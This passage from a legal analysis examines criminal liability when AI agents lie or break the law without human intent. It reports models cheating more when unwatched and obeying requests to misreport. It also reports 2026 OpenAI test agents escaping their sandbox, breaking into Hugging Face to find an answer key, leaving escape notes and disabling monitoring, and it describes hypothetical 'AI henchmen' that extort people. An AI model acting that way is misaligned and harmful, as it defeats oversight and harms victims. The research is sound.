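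Newer models are also more likely to recognize a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 realized that it was taking Vending-Bench and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a setup and that customer complaints were test questions. It also placed only small orders and bargained weakly, so its caution may have cost it money.

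Recognizing a test can change a model's misconduct as well as its profits. peralice added one line to a coding task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result of this quick experiment on one task very tentative. Anthropic's audit of the related model Mythos 5.2 suggests that the issue is wider. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, but that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior.

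These experiments would understate how often models deceive people in ordinary use if models generally behave better when they recognize a test, and overstate it if some models lie more freely because no real person appears to be at risk. A firm that cites a clean test result as proof of reasonable care would have to show that its agent behaves the same way when the agent has no reason to suspect a test.

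## Experiments and surveys on people who delegate to machines

A user whose AI agent lies unprompted may be innocent, or may have wanted the lie but preferred not to ask for it. Behavioral scientists have tested whether people cheat more when a machine can cheat for them, and whether others then blame them less.

### Ten die rolls

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a game in which people could earn small sums by lying. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

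In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The researchers randomly assigned each person who used the program one of three ways to instruct it:

- **Rules:** the participant stated which number to report for each possible roll.
- **Example data:** the participant trained the program on one of three sets of past reports, which were accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six.
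- **A goal:** the participant set a seven-step dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| Who reported, and how | Share of participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| The program, following rules | About 75% |
| The program, trained on example data | About 50% |
| The program, given a goal | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results.

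The 15% figure is close to what chance would produce, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest and people turning it at random would have picked that setting about 14% of the time. Other results show that participants were not choosing at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants turned the dial to maximum profit, at least twice as many as chance would produce. The middle settings are harder to interpret, since some people may have seen them as a reasonable compromise and not as a request for false reports.

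### Wanting the result without naming the method

The dial matters most for offenses that require intent, because it leaves less evidence of a plan to cheat. A participant who tells the program to report a six whenever it sees a one has put the lie in writing, much as Michael Coscia's cancellation rules recorded his plan. Turning the dial to profit shows only that the participant wants money. Köbis and colleagues think that vague controls let people cheat without having to see themselves as cheats.

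A vague instruction would protect a defendant less in this game than in business. No honest report could earn more than 35 cents, so anyone who understood the game and chose maximum profit must have expected false reports. A trader who tells an agent to maximize profit can truthfully say there are lawful ways to do so, and leaving the method open is probably not the deliberate avoidance that wilful blindness requires. The experiment makes it plausible that some people who give open-ended instructions want dishonesty, but it cannot show how many traders do.

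Deniability also does not explain all of the dishonesty. Honesty fell by about 20 points even when participants had to spell out the false reports as rules, which the researchers had not expected. They had predicted that more people would choose to delegate when the controls were vague. People took advantage of the vague dial when they had it, but about half chose to delegate whichever controls they had.

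### Written requests to people and to chatbots

Most AI agents now take instructions in ordinary language. In a third experiment, 390 people each wrote instructions for a human helper and for a chatbot. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for false reports, far fewer than with the dial. The researchers found no significant difference between instructions to humans and to machines.

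Independent readers thought 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, so some writers had apparently hinted at more cheating than they later admitted. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the helper to do what was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". A jury would have to interpret the instructions as those readers did, and this hint would be better evidence against its writer than a dial setting.

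The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 human helpers and to OpenAI's GPT-4. The humans could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. A similar experiment used a tax game. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

| Share who obeyed requests to cheat as much as possible | Die rolls | Tax game |
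|---|---|---|
| Human helpers | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 61% |

In the tax game, people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to. They wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%.

The difference in obedience is much larger, and it matters for the intent gap. A human helper can prevent the fraud by refusing, or may agree and later testify, as Coscia's programmer did. An employer who uses a compliant model instead removes a possible check on his dishonesty and a possible witness, although the model's log may still contain his request.

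### Messages that tell a model not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues tested whether a short warning would stop four models from carrying out the most dishonest die-roll requests. One warning said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, another said that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is dishonest, and the strictest prohibited misreporting. The researchers put each warning either in the system prompt, where a deployer's standing instructions go, or at the end of the user's message.

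GPT-4 usually stopped cheating after any of the warnings. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually went on cheating unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's message. A dishonest user is unlikely to add the prohibition. A company could add it automatically, but would have to anticipate the particular kind of cheating. Warnings generally worked better in the tax game.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models with a more serious request. It instructed them to protect a company's profits in a scenario that involved covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half the runs, and seven did so systematically. The other four resisted, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Köbis and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of requests to cheat fully on die rolls, so a model that refuses to hide a violent crime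 may still lie about a die roll when only 25 cents is at stake. All 16 models are older than the Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 models in the vending-machine tests.

### Replications, and cases where delegation helps

Independent replications of the die-roll delegation experiments are hard to find. The closest is a *Replication Report* on a related study by Leib and colleagues. In that study, advice that encouraged dishonesty increased it by about 15%, whether the advice came from AI or from a person. The report confirmed the result by reanalyzing the original data, which tests the calculations but not whether new participants would behave the same way.

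By contrast, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) describes research in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent, and research in which programming an agent made them think about long-term consequences and cooperate more. People also hide behind human agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment on sharing money in which people tended to choose the human agents who would give away the least.

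Köbis and colleagues similarly found that participants who could choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest agents. They chose fully dishonest ones more often when the agents were machines. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which moral AI agents at first increase cooperation but can make cooperative people rarer over time, until fewer people want such agents. No experiment has tested the model yet.

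Köbis and colleagues recruited participants for the die-roll game through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, had no identifiable victim, and knew that nobody would prosecute them. The task predicts some real misconduct, such as fare-dodging and deceptive selling, but a trader deciding how to instruct an agent has far more to gain and could go to prison. It is unclear whether the larger gain or the risk of prison would matter more.

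### Blame when the user says only "make money"

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American adults about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one experiment, just over 50 people read each of three versions and rated blame from 0 to 100. The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person.

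| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Make money | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| Neither: the AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

The middle row illustrates the intent gap. Participants blamed the user 37 points less when he left the method to the AI, although their blame was still far from zero. The lower blame may be reasonable, since he had asked for nothing illegal. But the experiment did not include a user who expected the hacking and kept quiet about it, so it doesn't show whether people would recognize that his silence was deliberate.

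How a lawyer describes the system could also affect how much people blame the user. Other participants gave the user who had asked only for money 28 points of blame instead of 50 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model directing a separate software tool.

They also added a developer to the story. In one version, the developer released the AI even though tests had shown it could attack banks, and in the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both, whereas the law may treat the first developer as reckless and the second as merely negligent. The comparison is imperfect because the user ordered the hacking only in the first version. In the second version, adding the developer significantly reduced the user's blame but barely affected the AI's.

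### Whether people think a machine can have a guilty mind

Much of this blame depends on people treating software as if it knew what it was doing. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about a farm manager who used a fertilizer that polluted groundwater. Depending on the version, the manager was a man, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not.

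Participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the man or the company, and they did not say that it "knew" only in a figurative sense. Whether the manager knew had a large effect on blame (partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation a factor accounts for, was 0.22). Whether the manager was a man, a company or a robot had a small effect (0.04), with the robot receiving somewhat less blame. In earlier work that Stuart and Kneer cite, people were as willing to attribute lies and deceptive intentions to a robot as to a human.

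Jurors might therefore accept that an AI sales agent knew its statement was false. That could help the salesman who switched it on argue in his defense that the agent was the real liar.

### Studies that disagree about where blame goes

McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that people blamed drivers and soldiers who caused harm themselves more than those who had left the driving or fighting to a machine. As the drivers and soldiers became less involved, people shifted blame to others.

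But *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found no special tendency to blame machines or excuse them. In three studies, 628 people blamed whichever party had broken a rule, human or machine, and blaming one reduced their blame for the other. This fits Carro and Lagnado's results fairly well, because the user who ordered the hacking had broken a rule and the one who asked only for money had not.

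Human oversight seems to affect how people judge the humans more than how they judge the AI. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments, with a total of 780 people, about a hospital AI that wrongly gives a dying patient low priority. In the first, participants rated the AI's responsibility almost the same whether a nurse had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no role after launch. Removing the nurse's role changed her responsibility rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and also changed the ratings of the IT staff and the hospital's board.

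People may blame a machine less when they are reminded of the humans involved. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of reactions to harm caused by algorithms, participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their answers blamed the AI a little less (partial eta squared 0.04). Participants were not randomly assigned to mention anyone, so being reminded of the humans may not be why they blamed the AI less.

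### Mock jurors who cannot blame the AI

A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the share of blame that people assign to the AI. They asked 199 Americans on Prolific to divide fault for accidental harms, such as lost data, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

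Three participants had started with the same split of fault in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then gave the AI's share to the deployer. Another divided it among the other parties in proportion to the fault they already had. The third reduced the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

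Of the answers that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of its share to the victim or the user. That figure assumes that all of the AI's share belonged to the deployer. The study's stricter measure, which counts only cases where the victim or user gained more than a proportional share, is 27%. Even this may include some people who changed their minds, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still included.

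Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that a company could use "autonomous decision-making" as a defense, but they argue that public anger at an AI system can also help investigators find the human decisions behind it. They cite a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny care while knowing it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made the decisions.

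### From a blame rating to a verdict

These participants read short stories and answered alone, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The stories described what everyone had done, which is often the main dispute in a fraud trial. Nguyen and colleagues studied only accidents in civil cases, where jurors divide responsibility. Criminal jurors decide whether each defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, so blame they place on an AI system need not fall on anyone else.

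Mock jurors may also be too harsh on a user. In *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, Merz and Terrucha let participants punish a human or an AI whose choice led to a fair or unfair outcome, sometimes by accident. Their preliminary results suggest that people punish mainly for the outcome and give little weight to a human's intentions. Jurors who reasoned this way might convict a trader because his agent's victims lost a lot of money, unless the judge made clear that they must first find intent.

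## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents and the response of law enforcement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the main real case so far of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally.

Computer intrusion is a different offense from fraud, but it raises the same problem when an AI agent acts, because the law requires an intent that perhaps no person had. OpenAI gave the agents a hacking test, and they looked for the answers on another company's computers, which nobody had asked them to do. Similarly, a trader may ask an agent only to make a profit, and the agent may do so by spoofing.

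### Hundreds of agents leave a test

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), describes an isolated test environment with a single link to outside software. OpenAI had left out the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous hacking. The agents escaped, reached Hugging Face's internal systems around July 11, and carried out about 17,000 actions with little or no human direction. They were looking for an answer key so that they could cheat on the test, according to a letter to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026).

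Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, says about 700 agents took part. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST says some agents' reasoning showed that they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and that they did not try to notify a human. Similar reasoning in a human hacker's notes would be strong evidence of intent.

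Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, two of which did not notice. Cohen and her coauthors report that a configuration mistake left the tests connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no access. A model that believed those instructions might have mistaken real systems for practice targets. A person who made that mistake would have a good defense, because he would not have meant to enter anyone's computer without permission. The OpenAI agents that recognized they were out of scope are harder to excuse. Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models, according to BBC reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

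### Who accessed the computers, and who meant to

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information. Much of this is easy to prove, because Hugging Face had not authorized the agents and they obtained confidential information, including credentials.

It is less clear who accessed the servers. The statute cannot punish an AI agent, so a prosecutor would have to treat the agents' access as OpenAI's. A civil case suggests that judges might accept this. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that logged in to Amazon customers' accounts with their permission and shopped for them. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the judge applied existing computer-access rules, found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims, and ordered a preliminary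 injunction, which is on hold during an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

Intent is a more serious obstacle, and the Perplexity case helps less with it. Amazon alleged that Comet kept entering the accounts after Amazon had expressly told Perplexity to stop, so Perplexity knew what its product was doing and had a chance to end it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it days later.

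Alston & Bird, a law firm, sorts autonomous hacking into three scenarios:

- A user tells the agent to hack. The agent is his tool and the intent is his.
- A user gives a broad or vague instruction, and the agent breaks in somewhere while carrying it out. A court might ask whether this was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation.
- The agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated. Criminal intent is then much harder to establish.

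OpenAI's tests do not clearly fit any of these. The company asked for hacking, a far more suggestive instruction than "maximize profit", but only inside the test. Foreseeability is also a doubtful substitute for intent, since it usually shows only negligence or recklessness, and the CFAA requires the access itself to be intentional.

### The recklessness route

Cohen and her coauthors think the CFAA provision that covers a person who recklessly causes damage offers a plausible theory of liability despite this problem. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could be reckless.

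But the same provision requires intentional access without authorization, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. That covers a burglar who means to enter a house and carelessly breaks a vase, but OpenAI would be more like the owner of a dog that got into the house by itself. Victims who sue under the CFAA face the same requirement because they must show a violation of the statute, which also expressly bars them from suing under it for negligent software design.

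The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite do not remove the difficulty, because in both the defendant intended the access and only the damage was unplanned. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who wrote a self-copying program to get into other people's computers. It spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent where Porsche deliberately sent the car a remote software update that caused unintended damage. OpenAI wanted its agents to stay in the test environment, so a prosecutor would have to extend both rulings from unintended damage to unintended access.

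On August 3, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. Alston & Bird had also found no case on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by AI agents. The lawsuits filed since then give judges a chance to consider the question, but California's suit, the largest of them, can be decided without answering it.

In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump had already told federal prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled hacking. The order covers anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", wording that assumes a human user. It does not change the elements of the offense.

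### What OpenAI knew before July 10

The case for guilty knowledge became stronger over the summer. In early August, lawyers believed that the agents had reached the internet on July 9, two days before the break-in. LASST later alleged that agents had reached the internet by May 26 and had taken control of an internal software tool on June 26. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents began trying to access private Hugging Face data on July 10.

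Much depends on what OpenAI's staff understood on July 5. If they realized that agents had broken out, resuming the tests two days later was a known risk. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were "running amok", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California is less definite and alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of the escape. The difference matters in criminal law because someone who ignores a sign has seen it and may be reckless, while someone who misses it may only be careless.

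The 15 attorneys general listed other warning signs. An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and somebody or something had disconnected the monitoring in earlier tests. News reports also said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from high-speed tests.

None of this comes close to proving wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*, because employees who cannot keep up with their monitoring have not chosen to remain ignorant. An instruction to stop reading the alerts would be evidence of such a choice.

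Suppose, though, that one employee knew the filters were off, a second knew about the compromised tool and a third had read the agent's notes. A court could combine what they knew, as the First Circuit did with the bank's employees, and find that OpenAI knew its agents might attack outsiders. That would still not show that anyone intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. Under the broader definition of intent in the Third Circuit's model instructions, it would be enough that someone was practically certain of an intrusion, but the public evidence does not show that either.

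OpenAI's position would be worse if the same thing happened again, because anyone who approves a similar test now can hardly claim that an escape was unimaginable. According to California, the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October, OpenAI also reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

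### From a letter to a lawsuit

State authorities responded quickly and relied on consumer law from the start. In their August 3 letter, the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely. Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

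The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports this, citing ABC News.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers unlawful interference with the public's health, safety or comfort. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and misled people by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI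 as science fiction.

Here "knowingly" refers to Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knew it was developing dangerous models without adequate protection. He does not have to show that the company knew about the attack while it was happening. The alleged deception was also committed by people rather than by an agent, since it consists of what the company told the public about its precautions.

| Claim | State of mind the plaintiff must prove |
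|---|---|
| Federal computer crime (CFAA) | Intent to access the computer without authorization |
| LASST's claim, based on California's computer-crime law | Knowingly accessing the systems, or causing the access, without permission |
| California's claim of deception under the Unfair Competition Law | None, if the company's statements were likely to mislead the public |
| California's claim of public nuisance | At most, knowledge of the hazard |

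California courts have described liability under the Unfair Competition Law as strict. For public nuisance, the closest guide is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint in homes. The appeals court required proof that the paint companies had promoted their product knowing of the danger, but not that they wanted any child to be poisoned.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state calls risky, Boone reports. The complaint also asks for civil penalties and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The dispute also matters for intent, because any record of who noticed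 what in May and June would be among the documents OpenAI holds.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be singling out his company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He said most of the incidents the company had identified were low severity, and that since July it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. His point about other labs may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it does little to answer either claim. If every major lab has found the problem, it will be easier to argue that the next intrusion was foreseeable. As of November 17, Bot Mutiny knew of no ruling in the case.

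### The claim that does use a hacking law

LASST chose the more difficult route, alleging that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused someone or something to access them, in violation of California's computer-crime law. Because LASST can rely on the allegation of causing access, it need not show that OpenAI itself entered the servers.

A California statute that took effect in January 2026 bars a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its agents did the hacking on their own. But LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is an element of the claim. LASST's best evidence of this is its timeline from May to July.

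LASST also has to show that the intrusion injured LASST itself. As its injury, it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public, which is a weak connection to a break-in at another company. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Even a victory for LASST might change little, because the injunction it wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers, or causing access to them, through its agents without authorization. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the July intrusion while it was happening, an identical one next year might not breach the order. California avoids this problem by requesting changes to the testing itself.

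### Two readings of the enforcers' choice

One reading is that the intent gap is real and the authorities avoided it. Hundreds of agents broke into a company, and some were apparently aware that they should not. The state claims that followed concern unsafe development and misleading promises. If a dozen employees had carried out the same attack to help OpenAI pass a test, prosecutors could have charged them and, under respondeat superior, the company. When agents carry out the attack, Alston & Bird expects that the intent or knowledge the CFAA requires may be difficult to prove if the conduct was truly unforeseen.

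The opposite reading is that existing law was sufficient. The enforcers had subpoenas, a defendant they could find and that had money, and claims that could lead to penalties and a court order. Some commentators had described the affair from the beginning as "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people decided to run the tests with the safeguards off. Whitmer also speaks of enforcing existing laws, and Alston & Bird takes the Perplexity ruling as a sign that judges may look to the companies that develop, deploy and supervise an agent.

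The choice of claims is weaker evidence for the gap than it first appears. State attorneys general cannot prosecute federal crimes and often bring consumer-protection cases, so most of them would probably have used the same statutes whatever anyone at OpenAI had intended. Bonta's choice is somewhat stronger evidence, because he could enforce California's own computer-crime law. But a civil suit has a lower burden of proof and lets him ask for safer testing, which a conviction would not directly provide, so he might have preferred one even if he had an incriminating email.

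The second reading is also limited, because California's claims work only against a developer like OpenAI, which is large, made public promises about safety and ran tests that could endanger a great many people. A small trading firm whose agent spoofs for an afternoon may have made no such promises and created no comparable danger. Its regulator would have to rely on the spoofing statute, and would still face the question of who intended to cancel the orders.

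## Whether gaps in liability reward unsafe design

If nobody at a trading firm intended its AI agent to cancel orders, a spoofing prosecution will probably fail and the firm may keep the profit. Some legal scholars worry that this affects which AI systems companies build and buy. They argue that when liability depends on what a person knew or wanted, a company can reduce its legal risk by knowing less about its AI agents and giving them less specific instructions. Agents that a company has neither studied nor restricted are harder to steer and inspect, so in their view the law gives companies a reason to use less well aligned systems.

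The engineering step does not always hold, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied in the vending-machine test even though its main instruction was to maximize profit. A vague goal may do little harm if the model is well trained, but it is more dangerous when nobody has tested how the model will act on it.

### Two ways to deploy the trading agent

A simple model of the legal step treats the penalty as a cost that a company may or may not have to pay:

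expected sanction = chance of detection × chance of proving the required state of mind × penalty

This is what a firm can expect to pay once its agent has spoofed. Multiplying it by the chance that the agent spoofs during a year gives the firm's expected yearly cost.

Suppose the futures firm can choose between two agents. The restricted agent has detailed legal limits, and the firm logs its orders and reasoning. The profit-only agent has no limits and no logs. The penalty for spoofing is $50 million, and a year of spoofing earns $4 million. All the numbers are illustrative.

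| | Restricted agent | Profit-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it spoofs in a year | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of detection if it does | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of proving intent | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of proving negligence | 10% | 80% |
| Yearly cost of limits and logs | $1 million | None |

The logs help investigators detect spoofing and show that an employee saw it and carried on. Without them, investigators still have the exchange's order records, but little evidence of what anyone at the firm knew. If the law requires intent, the expected sanctions for a year are:

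- restricted agent: 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.30 × $50 million = $0.9 million
- profit-only agent: 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.02 × $50 million = $0.2 million

The next table shows the expected profit from spoofing minus the sanction and the cost of safeguards. It assumes that both agents earn the same from lawful trading and that the penalty is the same under every rule.

| What the law requires | Restricted agent | Profit-only agent |
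|---|---|---|
| Intent | −$1.5 million | +$1.8 million |
| Negligence | −$0.9 million | −$6.0 million |
| Neither (strict liability) | −$3.6 million | −$8.0 million |

Under the intent rule, the profit-only agent leaves the firm $3.3 million better off. It remains more profitable until prosecutors have a 35% chance of proving intent against the firm that uses it. Only $0.7 million of the difference comes from lower sanctions, and the rest comes from extra spoofing profit and savings on safeguards. The profit-only agent can therefore be more profitable even for a firm that isn't worried about what its own records would show, as long as nobody is likely to take the profit away.

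Negligence and strict liability both make the restricted agent the better choice, but strict liability does not reward every safeguard. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish measures that prevent wrongdoing from measures that make it easier to detect. Strict liability encourages prevention but can have "perverse effects" on monitoring, because monitoring also uncovers wrongs that the firm must then pay for. In the example, a firm under strict liability could keep the limits and drop the logs, which would lower the chance of detection from 60% to 40% and the expected sanction from $3 million to $2 million.

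Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed rule, with high penalties that are reduced for firms that monitor and report. In this example, a penalty one-third lower for firms that keep logs would remove the disadvantage, since 60% of $33.3 million equals 40% of $50 million. Coffee (2022) describes other critics who similarly think harsh penalties lead companies to monitor less, because discovering and reporting a crime becomes more expensive.

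These analyses concern employees. The law attributes an employee's intent to the employer, which gives the employer a reason to prevent employees' crimes. When an AI agent spoofs without being told to and the law requires human intent, the firm loses much of its reason to invest even in prevention.

### Replacing employees with software

In the Oxford Law Blogs article summarizing his proposal, Diamantis warns that automation will "increasingly immunize corporations from most civil and criminal liability". A bank is liable if a human loan officer discriminates on purpose, but it may not be if lending software produces the same discriminatory pattern. He expects this to affect, in particular, when companies automate. Safe software takes years to train and test, and companies should introduce it through cautious pilots, but a company that gains legal protection by automating has a reason to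 do so before the software is ready.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who hires AI agents instead of a startup team and lets them work with no human oversight. If the agents defraud a customer, the company has no employee whose intent a court could attribute to it, and the founder may not have known about the fraud.

The best reply to Diamantis is that wages matter far more than liability. A firm that replaces ten traders with software saves their pay whether or not it fears prosecution. His prediction about civil liability also seems too broad, since negligence claims do not require intent and judges have already held businesses to what their chatbots told customers. His point about timing is harder to answer. A company that wants to save on wages has one less reason to delay automating if liability is weak.

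### Vague goals in place of instructions

Companies benefited from setting vague targets long before they had AI agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that middle managers sometimes break the law to meet their superiors' expectations and hide it to protect those superiors from liability. An AI agent could play the same role, and the die-roll experiments suggest that some people would welcome that.

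Arlen and Kraakman cite studies which found that certain corporate crimes were more common where pay or performance reviews depended on short-term profit. They doubt that courts could ban such incentives, because judges would struggle to distinguish a scheme that rewards good work from one that also rewards profitable misconduct. Courts would face the same difficulty with a profit goal given to an AI agent.

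However, a firm that wanted to minimize its liability would probably not tell its agent only to make a profit. Adding "obey all applicable laws" is easy and makes the firm look careful. Peterson and Nolette's imaginary startup gave its agent such an instruction, and the agent spoofed anyway. Firms may therefore have more legal incentive to include an untested instruction than to leave it out. Courts would find an untested instruction harder to recognize as a problem than a missing one, because the written record looks responsible.

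### Less monitoring, testing and interpretability

When a test catches an agent spoofing, anyone who reads the result then knows about the risk. In Perrier's self-driving car example, a company is reckless if it sees high error rates in simulated snow and deploys the software in winter anyway. In a similar medical example, he calls a company negligent because it never built the means to discover that its software worked badly for some patients. A company could therefore gain by testing a little and avoiding the tests it expects to fail.

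Interpretability tools raise the same problem, because they too can show employees what an agent is planning. Not all developers have tried to avoid such evidence. Google, for example, says it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks recorded in its own logs. By itself, that rule would discourage logging. They also cite product-liability rulings under which a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal", so a seller gains nothing by skipping the test. These rulings address this problem in civil claims about defective products, but not in spoofing prosecutions, which require actual intent.

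Mukherjee and Chang would go further and treat developers as knowing about risks described in their models' training data. But most large language models have probably been trained on some description of spoofing, so this rule would attribute much the same knowledge to careful and careless developers, and give neither group a reason to test.

### AI agents that do not refuse

An employee can refuse to commit fraud, so a company that wants the proceeds may prefer an AI agent that will not refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents "AI henchmen" if they serve their users loyally and obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the user, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

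They think AI henchmen could be better accomplices than people. An agent would not testify in return for a lighter sentence, and its user could erase its memory. It might even hide its crimes from the user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. In one of their fictional examples, criminals tell an agent to find people with large cryptocurrency gains and extort them, and it blackmails a 16-year-old out of $90,000.

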